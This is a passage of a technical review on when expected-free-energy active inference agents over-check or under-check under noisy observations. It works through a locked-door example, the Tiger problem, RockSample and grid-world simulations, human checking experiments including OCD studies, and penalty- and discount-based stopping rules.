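| 0 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.061 |
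| 2 | 0.988 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.0024 | 0 | 0.00097 |

At a belief of 0.988, a contrary reading would lower it only to 0.9, and the key would still be the better choice. The next check therefore has no decision value, although it offers 0.021 nats of information.

A run of checks can still have some value. Three "unlocked" readings in a row would take the belief from 0.988 to 0.1, and pushing would then save 0.8 on average. The chance of getting those three readings is about 1%, so three checks together are worth 0.0079. The agent does slightly better if it can decide after each reading whether to continue, so it should accept a penalty of up to 0.0083 per check.

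Wei also proves that the value of an observation is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information gain and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward or loss. An observation that provides no information therefore has no value. Measured from their midpoint, the rewards at the door run from −1 to 1, so $R_{\max}$ is 1. For the first check, the limit is 0.86 and the actual value is 0.4. At a belief of 0.988, the limit is 0.20, but the next check is worth nothing even though it is still informative.

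The last column of the table, the most reward worth giving up for a check, falls about as fast as the information gain. After the first reading, the gain is roughly 2.5 times that amount at every lead, because both are nearly proportional to the remaining doubt. So the gain falls at a reasonable rate here, but it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. If all the rewards were 100 times as large, a check at a lead of three would be worth up to 0.097, and an agent that checked only for information would stop too soon. If the agent couldn't push the door at all, it would need the key whatever the reading, so checking would be useless, but the first check would still provide 0.368 nats of information.

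### When a reward-maximising agent stops

The standard way to find the best policy is to plan over beliefs instead of states, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, developed with techniques from operations research. The value of a belief is the reward for the best action plus the average value of the beliefs that might follow:

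$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[R(b,a)+\beta\sum_o q(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_o)\Big],$$

where $b_o$ is the belief after observation $o$, and $\beta$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The equation has no term for information. A check earns its place only through the better actions that follow it.

At the door, without discounting, this agent stops at a lead of one if the penalty per check is 0.1, at two if it is 0.01 and at three if it is 0.001. An agent that checks only for information and plans one step ahead stops at leads of two, three and four when the penalties have the same values in nats. On average, it makes 1 to 1.5 more checks than the first agent.

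If neither checking nor delay reduces reward, even a reward-maximising agent has no reason to stop checking, because another run of checks might always avert a mistake. Unlike that agent, an active inference agent can prefer a check that has no bearing on any later choice, and will give up reward to make it.

The statistician Abraham Wald derived a stopping rule of the same form in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test tracks how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and stops when that ratio leaves an interval set by the tolerated error rates. To keep both kinds of error below 1%, the ratio has to reach about 99. With the 90% sensor, a lead of $n$ gives a ratio of $9^n$, so the test stops at a lead of three, after 3.7 checks on average, with an error rate of 0.14%. An agent that fixed the number of checks in advance would need nine to get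 an error rate that low. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

### The Tiger problem

The best-known test of this trade-off is the Tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. It can open a door or listen for the tiger. In the usual version, listening costs 1 and points to the correct door 85% of the time, the treasure is worth 10 and the tiger costs 100. If the game ends when the agent opens a door, and later rewards aren't discounted, the possible stopping points compare as follows:

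| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Probability of being right | Average reward for opening | Average number of listens | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best policy listens until one side leads by three sounds. At a lead of two, listening is still right because the agent can listen again if it hears a contrary sound. If it had to open a door immediately after one more listen, that listen would have no value, since even a contrary sound would leave the same door favoured.

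The best stopping point also depends on what else the agent could do with its time. If a new game begins whenever the agent opens a door, stopping at a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step, while stopping at three earns only 0.98. *Convex Is Back* (2025) finds that the optimal policy depends on how many games the agent plays, and that for either a single game or an endless series, it reduces to a simple pair of belief thresholds.

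*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020), which looks for faulty decisions by planners, assumes a planner should be at least 90% confident before opening a door. With the usual payoffs, opening a door at 90% confidence has an average reward of −1, the same as listening once. That makes 90% a sensible minimum, but the best policy for a single game is to wait for higher confidence.

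An active inference agent that used these payoffs as log-preferences and planned one step ahead would open a door at a lead of two. Opening is then worth 6.7, while listening is worth −0.965, including the information gain of 0.035 nats. The agent would therefore listen too little for a single game and lose 1.2 in net reward. The preferences far outweigh the epistemic term, and opening a door also reveals where the tiger is.

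Other kinds of agent can fail by stopping too early. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tested two agents built on language models, one of which kept a running belief in words. Both opened a door on the first turn in all 40 episodes, after a single 85% reading, and were right 80% of the time. By the table above, acting on one such reading loses 6.5 per game on average, even with no penalty for the reading. Writing the belief down did not change the agent's behaviour. *Belief-State Engine* attributes this to the lack of an explicit probability, which would have let the agent accumulate evidence.

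### An active inference agent meets the tiger

In *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021) simulated an active inference agent on the Tiger problem, recast as a T-shaped maze. The two upper arms stand for the doors and the lower arm for the place to listen. The agent visits the lower arm, learns which side holds the reward, and goes there.

This problem is much easier than the usual version. The cue in the lower arm reveals the answer, so one look is enough and the agent never has to decide when to stop listening. The penalty is also milder, with a utility of 2 for the reward and −2 for the tiger, compared with 10 and −100 in the usual version. The uncertainty is instead in the arms, which give the expected outcome 90% of the time.

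A noisy cue could change this result. If the cue were right 85% of the time, checking it first would give an expected 0.270 nats of information, while entering an arm would give 0.368. The arm's possible gains and losses would cancel out, so a one-step agent with these preferences would enter an arm without checking the cue.

Before the agent in the simulation has seen the cue, its search tree favours checking the lower arm twice in a row. The tree doesn't update on an imagined cue, so both upper arms still look risky at the second step. Once the real cue arrives, the agent builds a new tree and goes to the reward.

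Maisto and colleagues also tested their planner on RockSample, a larger problem in which noisy checks do matter. A rover has to collect valuable rocks and leave worthless ones, using a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks, the active inference planner earned 18.55 on average, compared with 16.80 to 21.47 for four reward-maximising planners. On an 11 × 11 grid with eleven rocks, it earned 15.84, compared with 18.64 to 21.75 for the three reward-maximising planners with results. Maisto and colleagues point out that their agent also tries to reduce uncertainty, which the score doesn't reward. The comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to this, because the planners also differ in how they search and represent rewards.

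### Wei's analysis of expected free energy

Wei asks how far an agent that minimises EFE can fall short of the best reward-maximising policy. To compare the two, Wei first writes EFE minimisation as planning over beliefs. The state is the agent's current belief, and the reward for an action is its pragmatic value plus its information gain. Standard EFE planning is open-loop, so the agent projects its belief forward without conditioning on imagined observations.

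The two reward functions have different shapes. In ordinary planning, the value $V(b)$ is convex in the belief: it sags in the middle and rises towards certainty. Information gain is concave: it peaks where the agent is unsure and falls to zero at both ends. Wei proves this by writing the gain as the entropy of the predicted reading, which is concave, minus the ambiguity, which is linear in the belief. For any concave function, the average over the beliefs that might follow a reading can't exceed its value at the present belief, so

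$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o)}\big[I(b_o)\big]\le I(b).$$

This is the formal basis of Wei's warning that information may distract the agent.

Wei suggests that rewarding the agent for having a low-entropy belief, which is a convex bonus, would distract it less. This makes no difference for a single step. At a belief of 0.988, such an agent would score −0.045 for a check and −0.066 for a step towards the key, a difference of the same 0.021 nats as with the original bonus. The change matters only over several steps, because an agent with a low-entropy belief keeps receiving the bonus whatever it does next.

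To rule out distraction, Wei assumes that preferences satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s\big(b_o(s)-b(s)\big)R(s,a)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[I_a(b)-I_a(b_o)\big].$$

On average, a reading must increase pragmatic value by at least as much as it reduces the information left to gain. The action $a$ must be the one the agent chooses *after* the reading. For a fixed action, the average gain in pragmatic value would always be zero, because under Bayes' rule the average belief after a reading equals the belief before it.

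At a belief of 50:50, the first check adds 0.4 to the expected reward and lowers the value of a further check by 0.222 nats, so the inequality holds. At a belief of 0.988, a check adds nothing to the expected reward and lowers the value of a further check by 0.0027 nats on average, so the inequality fails. But the condition is an average over the situations that the best policy meets, so it can hold overall because of the first check and still fail at the beliefs where late checking happens.

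### What the regret bound covers

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. Under Wei's assumptions, the regret of an agent that minimises EFE is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}+\frac{(C+1)\,\beta R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\bar I-\frac{C+1}{1-\beta}\,\bar I,$$

where $\bar I$ is the average information gain under the best policy, $\varepsilon$ limits the error in the agent's choice of actions, and $C$ limits how much more often the agent gets into a situation than the best policy does. An open-loop agent that values only reward has the same bound without the last term. This is the basis for Wei's claim that the epistemic term closes part of the gap.

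The improvement is modest. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1, the last term removes about 5% of the middle one. With a maximum reward of 10, it removes about 0.5%. The theorem compares upper bounds on regret, so the agent with the smaller bound doesn't necessarily have the smaller regret. The proof also assumes part of the advantage, namely that the error in the EFE agent's choices is no larger than the open-loop agent's.

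The more serious limitation for the door is the assumption that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, which a two-state lock can't meet. The proof needs this assumption to replace $\sqrt{2I}$ with $I$, because $I$ is at least as large as $\sqrt{2I}$ only from 2 nats upwards. Even a hidden state with eight equally likely values has only 2.08 nats of uncertainty, so one observation could satisfy the assumption and the next could not. In a world that doesn't change, the assumption must eventually fail, and late checking by definition happens when little information is left.

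A second problem is that the bound becomes infinite if the best policy never checks at a belief of 0.9986 but the EFE agent does, because no finite $C$ limits the ratio between the two policies.

Wei acknowledges that the assumptions are conservative. In many problems the uncertainty disappears within a few steps and the policies then differ very little, so Wei regards the theorem's setting as the harder one. That is plausible when some other action is clearly better than checking, but not when the alternatives are almost tied, as they are for an agent whose planning horizon ends before the open door. In that case, a gain of 0.0024 nats determines the choice, and the agent loses the whole reward for getting through.

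### What the bonus makes up for

The epistemic term does correct a fault in open-loop planning, which assigns no value to how a reading could improve later choices. In a Tiger variant where the penalty for opening the tiger's door is only 10, *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) reports that the best fixed plan is to listen at every step, however many steps there are. This plan never uses the observations, and it includes listening only because opening a door blindly is worse.

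Suppose the agent in the usual version could also wait without penalty. An open-loop planner that cared only about reward would then wait forever, although listening and acting on the answer would earn 5.2. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) similarly criticizes planners that start from a fully observed version of a problem, because an agent that knew the tiger's position would have no reason to listen. An information bonus can get the agent to listen only if the penalty for listening is smaller than the bonus, which is 0.270 nats. At the usual penalty of 1 nat, the one-step agent would wait too.

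At the door, the bonus comes remarkably close to the credit that is missing. These are the credits that different planners give to one check, with the stakes as before:

| Planner | Credit at 50:50 | Credit at a belief of 0.988 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, reward only | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop, reward and information (standard EFE) | 0.368 | 0.021 |
| Closed-loop, reward only | 0.4 | 0 |
| Closed-loop, reward and information | 0.768 | 0.021 |

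The match between the information bonus and the value of a check at 50:50 depends on the stakes. If the walk and the failed push each carried a penalty of 10, the first check would be worth 4, but the bonus would still be 0.368. Information gain is therefore a useful stand-in for the value of information when the modeller has scaled the preferences suitably, and it works better early on than later.

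### When active inference maximises reward

A stronger defence is that active inference can maximise reward exactly. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove this for an agent that knows how its actions change the world, updates its beliefs exactly, and has infinitely strong preferences. For such an agent, the usual way of selecting actions maximises reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. With a longer horizon, this method credits an action for every plan that begins with it, including plans the agent would not follow after seeing where the action led. Sophisticated inference, which counts only the continuations the agent would choose, maximises reward over any finite horizon.

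With infinitely strong preferences, information can only break ties between plans that earn the same reward, but endless checking at the door may result from such a tie. If success counts once and delay carries no penalty, "check, then fetch the key" and "fetch the key now" earn the same reward however strong the preferences are, so the agent still checks first because doing so gains an extra 0.0024 nats. Any penalty for checking or delay would make fetching the key now the better plan.

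Whether the agent breaks the tie by checking or by fetching the key depends on the definition of EFE. Da Costa and colleagues define it as risk over states plus ambiguity. Under that definition, the noisy check adds 0.325 nats of ambiguity to a plan's EFE and no other term offsets it, so the agent would fetch the key at once. The door agent uses epistemic plus pragmatic value instead, which leads it to choose the check.

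Da Costa and colleagues expect sophisticated inference to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward tasks. Their proofs make an advantage likely, but experiments are needed to measure its size at ordinary preference strengths.

Some proponents of active inference don't think agents should be judged by whether they maximise reward. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid and colleagues write that the agent's balance between exploring and exploiting may not maximise reward. In their view, reinforcement learning should include an information term only if it raises the long-run return, whereas active inference includes one from the start. An extra look may therefore not be a mistake in a model of a curious animal. But if a designer wants an artificial agent on the other side of the door, the designer's standard applies, and time spent on useless checks is a loss.

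### Paying for information twice

The argument for using the information-gain bonus as a stand-in for the value of information assumes open-loop planning. A closed-loop planner already accounts for each possible reading and the action it would take afterwards, so the expected reward of its plans includes the full value of information. Wei notes that sophisticated inference therefore treats reward as the best reward-maximising policy does, but that adding the information-gain bonus makes the two differ.

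At 50:50, the closed-loop planner values the first check at 0.4 because it allows a better choice. The bonus adds another 0.368 for the change in belief that makes that choice possible, so an agent that uses it will give up too much reward for checks. Suppose each check reduces reward by 0.01 and "locked" leads by two. The reward-maximising agent fetches the key, because further checks are worth at most 0.0083 each. The agent with the bonus checks again, because the next check brings 0.021 nats, which outweighs the 0.01 lost.

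The extra information bonus does no harm if every plan ends with an action that reveals the state. In the Tiger problem, opening a door shows where the tiger is, so a closed-loop planner expects 0.693 nats in total from any plan that ends with opening a door, whether the agent listens once or ten times first. The bonus is the same for all these plans, so it can't change their ranking. Fetching the key, however, reveals nothing about the lock, so the agent at the door can gain that information only by checking or pushing before it leaves.

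## Experiments with noisy checks in simulated agents and in people

The checking loop at the locked door is a calculation from the EFE formula and assumptions about the agent's preferences, planning horizon and sensor. To test whether agents actually get stuck this way, researchers have to give them a check to use and count how often they use it. Researchers have recently simulated agents that can check, but they mostly report task success rather than the number of checks. Psychologists have counted checks more carefully because excessive checking is a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

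### Three grid worlds with hidden layouts

In 2026, Nuijten and colleagues tested an EFE planner in three small grid worlds. In each one, part of the layout is hidden and stays the same for the whole episode, and the agent can spend a step on learning about it:

- Frozen Lake. The agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice that has two hidden holes. At every step it gets a noisy reading of every cell, and the noise grows with distance. A single SCAN makes all later readings 99.9% reliable.
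- RockSample. Three rocks lie on a 4 × 4 grid, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. Picking up a good rock earns 2, picking up a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. A CHECK gives one reading of one rock. The reading is exact if the agent is standing on the rock, 75% reliable from two cells away and worse from further off.
- Wumpus World. A 5 × 5 grid contains gold, four pits and a monster called the wumpus. The agent can sense that a hazard is next to it, but not on which side. A SCAN makes this sense 99.9% reliable for one step only.

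Each planner played 1,000 episodes of each game:

| Planner | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: average reward | RockSample: good rocks retrieved | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, can count on lucky events | 51.9% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Preferences only, corrected for optimism | 54.5% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Corrected, with the risk term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 24.0% |
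| Earlier method with ambiguity but no novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Full EFE | 95.9% | 4.01 | 98.7% | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, a scan permanently improves the sensor, so a planner that only minimizes ambiguity benefits from using it. In RockSample, a CHECK only improves the agent's knowledge of one rock. Only the planner with the novelty term used it, while the other four went straight to the exit.

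Nuijten and colleagues treat the quality of the rocks as a parameter of the model, so information about it counts as novelty. The lock in the door example is a hidden state. But since the lock never changes, an agent could treat it as a parameter too, and each reading would bring the same information gain either way.

The RockSample result is good evidence that an information term can make an agent use a noisy check well, but weaker evidence that an agent needs to value information for its own sake. Picking up an unchecked rock has an average payoff of −0.5. Checking while standing on the rock, and taking it only if it is good, raises the average to 1. A planner that foresaw its own learning would therefore use the check without any bonus for information, but the test didn't include such a planner. In Maisto and colleagues' RockSample tests, reward-maximising planners did well without such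 a bonus.

### How many checks the RockSample agent can have made

The full EFE agent took 8.56 steps per episode on average, while the others took 3. Nuijten and colleagues don't give the number of checks, but the step counts imply that the agent averaged at most about four for its three rocks. Getting to the exit takes three steps, and picking up the good rocks takes about 1.5 more, because half of the three rocks are good on average. That leaves about four steps for checks and detours together. The agent's reward was also close to the highest possible average of 4, which is 1 for leaving plus 2 for each of 1.5 good rocks.

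This agent did not get stuck, even though its planner counts the same information more than once. Like the planner for learned world models, it scores the novelty of each future step against the same belief and adds up the scores. Over its 12-step planning horizon, a plan to check one rock 12 times would get credit for 1.57 nats from two cells away and 8.3 nats from on top of the rock, although there are only 0.693 nats to learn about the rock's quality.

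The sensor's exact reading at distance zero probably limits the damage. A single check while standing on a rock shows its quality with certainty, as the perfect cue did in the T-maze, so the next round of planning assigns no novelty to checking it again. A version of RockSample in which the sensor is never more than 90% accurate would be a much harder test.

Frozen Lake is even less likely to produce a loop, because one scan is enough for the rest of the episode and the agent's prior over actions gives SCAN a tenth of the weight of a move, which works like a penalty of 2.3 nats.

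Wumpus World is more like the door example, since each scan lasts one step and usually leaves some doubt about where the hazard is. The prior penalises a scan by only 0.36 nats. However, the first scan from a cell is 99.9% reliable, so a second would add almost nothing and the agent has to move to learn more. In the two episodes that Nuijten and colleagues describe in detail, the full EFE agent alternated single scans with moves and reached the gold in 12 and 10 steps. It still failed in 59% of all episodes. The published success rates don't separate running out of time from falling into a pit, so we can't tell whether too much scanning caused some of the failures.

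### Doors and keys

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* uses a version of the door-and-key task from *MiniGrid*, a set of standard test environments. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door between two rooms and walk to a goal. It sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, has at most 35 steps and plans 20 steps ahead.

Over 100 episodes, the agent with the epistemic terms reached the goal 89% of the time, as did an agent with only preferences and the correction for optimism. An agent with neither the epistemic terms nor the correction succeeded in 4% of episodes. The paper concludes that the epistemic terms neither helped nor hindered, because the agent comes across the key and the door while moving around and doesn't need a special trip to gather information.

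That is right for the success rate, but the agent with the epistemic terms took longer, averaging 30.7 steps compared with 27.3. Given how much the episodes varied, a gap of 3.4 steps is unlikely to be chance. The agent may have spent the extra steps looking around, or it may have taken different routes. The average reward was almost the same (0.85 and 0.86), so the extra steps had little effect on it.

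An earlier test by the same group favoured the epistemic terms. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, used a 4 × 4 door-and-key world and 200 episodes. The agent with epistemic terms earned 0.92 on average, compared with 0.82 for the agent without them, and it first saw the key after 1.28 steps instead of 2.0. But the agent without epistemic terms also lacked the correction for optimism, and that kind of agent succeeded in only 4% of episodes in the larger world. The 2025 result therefore shows an improvement over a weaker planner than the one in the comparison that ended in a tie.

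In both tests, the agent is uncertain mainly because its view is limited, not because its observations are noisy. Once it has seen where the key is, it has no reason to look again.

### The agent that stayed with one food source

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (September 2026) reports an active inference agent that keeps returning to the same source of information. The foraging environment described earlier has two food sources in opposite corners, and at high precision the agent rarely leaves one of them.

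The paper compares the active inference agent with one that follows the maximum occupancy principle, which means it acts to keep as many different future paths open as possible. The maximum occupancy agent has no preferences or information term, and it avoids starving only because a dead agent has no choices left. When the active inference agent's precision was set so that both lived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

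Poor planning is an unlikely explanation. The paper rewrites EFE as a Bellman equation, a recursion over beliefs like that of sophisticated inference, with a discount factor $\beta$ added:

$$G(s,b,a)=g(s,b,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s',b')\big].$$

Here $s$ is the agent's position and energy, $b$ is its belief about the food, and $g$ is the risk plus ambiguity of the next step. The computer solves this equation in advance for a grid of beliefs spaced 0.1 apart, so the agent has a fixed rule for every situation and doesn't need to replan. The recursion doesn't count the same information twice, and it has no fixed horizon beyond which rewards disappear.

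The agent has a reason to stay at a source because the source keeps changing. In one version, a full source has a 20% chance of becoming empty at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of filling up. The reading at a source is exact, but one step later the agent is only 80% sure of the source's state, so each further reading provides 0.50 nats of information. Eight steps at one source yield about 4 nats, while the eight-step walk to the other yields 0.693 nats on arrival.

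The definition of EFE adds to the attraction. EFE in this paper is the sum of ambiguity and the risk over position and energy, and ambiguity is 0.693 nats lower at a food source than elsewhere. This advantage is the same at every step, however well the agent knows whether there is food. It would persist even if the food never changed, unlike the incentive at the door.

The agent has to eat, and staying at a food source keeps it alive for thousands of steps, so this behaviour shouldn't be called a checking loop. The paper attributes the behaviour to both survival and information, but it includes no experiment that removes the ambiguity term to separate the two.

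The loop at the door is derived from the formula, and these simulations don't measure it. Tests of active inference usually report success, reward or steps, and rarely count surplus checks. An experimenter could easily count them by recording, at each check, whether any possible reading would have changed what the agent did next.

### How often people look

Experiments on people have come closer to such a count. Morein-Zamir, Shahper and colleagues (2018), in *Free operant observing in humans*, adapted a task developed for rats. "Free operant" means that participants could press any key at any time. They pressed two keys to earn rewards of 50 pence. Only one of these keys worked at a time, and the working key changed without warning, every 16 seconds on average. Pressing a third key cost 5 pence and showed for 1.5 seconds which one was working.

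The main results for healthy participants come from two experiments, with 79 and 60 people, in which each person did one condition for ten minutes:

| Condition | Median presses of the observing key per minute |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Baseline | 4.15 |
| Rewards take about twice as many presses | 4.74 |
| Working key changes every 10 seconds on average | 5.15 |
| Pressing the wrong key can lose 50 pence | 9.66 |
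| **Second experiment (all with losses)** | |
| Looking costs 5 pence | 8.15 |
| Looking costs 15 pence | 8.00 |
| Looking takes three presses on average | 16.93 |

At baseline, people looked about once every 14 seconds, roughly as often as the working key changed. The cue was always right, but it made sense to look again because the key could change, just as the door in the earlier example could relock.

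The possibility of losing money had by far the clearest effect on looking. This fits the value of information better than information gain, because finding out which key works is equally informative whether or not the wrong key can lose money, but is worth more when it prevents a loss. Faster changes in the working key made each look more informative, but they increased looking only among people who already looked a lot.

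Other results don't fit either measure well. In a second session, the experimenters told participants there would be no more losses. Those who had faced losses still looked 8.1 times a minute on average, compared with 4.4 for those who never had. The difference lasted for eight of the ten minutes. Morein-Zamir and colleagues suggest that looking had become a habit.

Tripling the price of a look also made no detectable difference to how often people looked. They earned £8.10 on average instead of £16.24. At eight looks a minute for ten minutes, an extra 10 pence per look would come to £8, nearly all of the gap. An agent that weighed each look against its cost should have looked less often, unless every look was worth much more than 15 pence to it.

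When the effort was tripled, people pressed about twice as often as before, which wasn't enough to make up for the presses that produced no cue. They saw the cue less often, but their losses did not increase significantly, and they earned £5.51.

The experimenters also counted presses made while the cue was already showing, which could not give people any new information. In the second experiment, 15% of participants made at least one such press at the standard price, 25% at the triple price and 65% when looking took several presses. Even in that last group, these presses were infrequent. Plainly useless checking was therefore rare, but the count was strict because it treated a press just after the cue disappeared as an ordinary look, even though that press would have been nearly as useless.

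Useless presses were more common in earlier work with rats, particularly after a drug that acts on dopamine receptors. People had to give up a tenth of a reward to look, while the rats did not. The cue also stayed on longer for the rats, which gave them more time for useless presses, so the comparison can't show how much this loss mattered.

### Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder

Morein-Zamir and colleagues then compared 21 patients with OCD and 21 healthy controls. Everyone did the baseline task and then the version with losses. At baseline, the patients looked a median of 7.7 times a minute, compared with 4.15 for the controls. When losses became possible, the controls looked more often, as healthy people had in the other experiments, but the patients didn't, and the two groups ended up looking about equally often.

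The patients did not earn more money by looking more. At baseline, they avoided the idle key more than the controls did, even though pressing it carried no penalty, and they did not press the working key more. Nearly all the patients but none of the controls were taking medication, which may have affected the comparison.

Sensor noise can't explain why the patients looked more, because the cue was always right, but several of the other mechanisms could. People would look more often if they thought the working key changed faster than it does, or if their certainty faded quickly between looks. They would also look more if they strongly disliked pressing the wrong key, even when a mistake carried no penalty, and real losses might then make little difference. Morein-Zamir and colleagues think it more likely that patients settle on a strategy and find it hard to change. The experiment measured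 presses and anxiety but not what people believed about the keys, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

### Replaying a noisy picture

*Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* (Baptista, Maheu and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest human experiment on noise itself. The 28 healthy participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged whether it was drifting left or right. Only some of the dots moved together, and the task was harder when fewer did. Before answering, participants could replay the display as often as they wanted. Each replay had the same direction and difficulty but placed the dots differently, so it was much like a fresh reading from the lock sensor.

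People replayed harder displays more. An increase of one standard deviation in difficulty multiplied the expected number of replays by about 2.5. This agrees with the calculation for the door, where a poor sensor led to longer runs of checks than a good one when the penalty for each check was small. But the result doesn't show that people value information for its own sake, because replaying the dots until they feel sure enough would produce the same pattern, as would Wald's sequential test.

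Surprisingly, at the same level of difficulty, people were less accurate after replaying the display, and the drop was largest for easy displays. If each viewing is right 70% of the time, an ideal observer who combines three independent viewings should be right 78% of the time. Baptista and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected an identical display and been confused by the differences, or that repeated checking may interfere with perception. A simpler possibility is that people asked for a replay when they had blinked or lost concentration, which would lower accuracy on those trials even if the replay helped. To test this, an experimenter would have to assign replays at random.

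The study also measured metacognition, or how well people judge their own performance. In a separate task, participants rated their confidence after each answer. Those whose ratings tracked their accuracy better also adjusted their replays more closely to the difficulty. An indirect measure, based on which of two answers people chose to stand by, showed no such relationship.

The results from two questionnaires are hard to reconcile. People who distrusted their own memory and attention adjusted their checking less to the difficulty, as one would expect of an agent that treats all its sensors as poor. People who reported more obsessive-compulsive symptoms adjusted it more, even though the two questionnaires were positively correlated. With 28 participants and p-values of 0.039 and 0.019, neither result is firm, and Baptista and colleagues call for a replication of the second.

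### A theory of pathological doubt

In *Negative self-schemas drive pathological doubt in OCD*, Schoeller (2023) also uses active inference to explain the persistent doubt in OCD, calling it "hyperactive inference". According to this account, the doubt that drives a patient to check a door comes from a deeper belief that one is unreliable or dangerous, rather than from uncertainty about the door. That belief produces anxiety, and the patient performs a ritual such as checking or washing to create evidence against it. The evidence brings relief, but it can't settle a question about the self, so the doubt returns.

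The article is a short opinion piece without a simulation or new data, so it is best read as a hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that rituals will continue as long as the negative belief about the self does, and that treatment should address that belief.

The EFE formula would not obviously produce this behaviour. Schoeller describes the patient's picture of the self as uncertain, but also as a distorted belief held with too much certainty. Perhaps the patient is certain of being unpredictable. Whether the belief is uncertain or firm matters a great deal for epistemic value, because a firm belief leaves little information to gain.

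Information seeking also doesn't explain why someone would repeat a check that gave a clear answer. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to be careful or careless, and believes that a careful person locks the door 99% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. One perfect view of the lock gives him, on average, 0.022 nats of information about which kind of person he is. Looking at the same lock again gives him none, since he already knows whether it is locked. For him to keep checking, something would have to bring back the doubt between looks.

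Memory is a plausible candidate. Baptista and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which repeated checking made people less confident in their memory of what they had checked and, to some extent, made that memory less accurate. In the forgetting calculation for the door, the agent's certainty faded at a fixed rate no matter how often it checked. If checking also makes the memory less trustworthy, each check would add to the need for another.

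## Ways to end the checking and what each costs

The simplest way to end a checking loop is to penalize each check. A designer can also stop the agent from checking once it is confident enough, limit the number of checks, or change how much the agent values information. None of these works for every cause of looping, and a badly chosen setting can make the agent act before it has enough information.

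### Charging for checks or for time

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) works out when an AI agent should ask for missing information if asking has a cost. If the agent doesn't ask, its uncertainty stays at $H$. If it asks, its uncertainty falls to $H-I$ on average, but it pays a cost $c$, which a weight $w$ converts into nats. Asking is therefore better only if

$$I>w\,c.$$

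In the door example, the agent can get stuck in a loop when checks carry no penalty and no other action scores higher. Even a small penalty on checking ends this loop. A penalty is less effective if the lock can change, because the expected information gain from a check rises again while the agent isn't looking. After enough steps without a reading, the gain returns to almost 0.368 nats, so only a penalty above that ends the checking permanently. A penalty that large also prevents the first check.

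The rule also depends on a good estimate of the gain. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) uses information gain minus cost to decide whether an interaction is worth its resources, and points out that a system has to estimate the gain before the interaction. An agent that wrongly distrusts its sensor gets that estimate wrong, so it can keep checking for longer at the same cost per check.

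A penalty per unit of time works differently because it also applies to walking to the key. For an agent with a one-step horizon, the first step of the walk incurs the same penalty as a check, so the penalty cancels out. After three "locked" readings, checking still scores 0.0024 nats higher than walking. But a time penalty does help an agent that plans four steps ahead and counts success only once. At 0.01 nats per step, fetching the key now scores 2.970 and checking first scores 2.962, so the agent fetches the key.

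A discount factor $\gamma$ also puts a price on time. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses one to decide when a language model has reasoned long enough to act. Stopping at step $t$ earns $\gamma^t$ if the action matches the one the model would choose after reasoning in full. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the probabilities of a match at steps $t_1$ and $t_2$, waiting for the later step is worthwhile when

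$$\frac{\ln\rho_2-\ln\rho_1}{t_2-t_1}\ge-\ln\gamma.$$

Suppose the door agent must decide in advance whether to make one, three or five checks, and then believe the majority result. It would be right 90%, 97.2% or 99.1% of the time, respectively. Going from one check to three raises the log-probability of being right by 0.038 per extra check, and going from three to five raises it by 0.010 per extra check. With $\gamma=0.97$, each step subtracts 0.030, so the agent makes three checks and accepts a 2.8% chance of error. With $\gamma=0.95$, it makes only one check and accepts a 10% chance.

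A discount discourages delay only if the agent expects something good on balance. If it expects only an unpleasant walk, postponing the walk makes it count for less, which gives the agent a new reason to keep checking.

A high penalty per check leads to the opposite error, too little checking, because information gain doesn't grow with the stakes. If the walk and the failed push each carried a penalty of 10, an open-loop agent with a penalty of 0.5 per check would skip the first check even though it is worth eight times its penalty.

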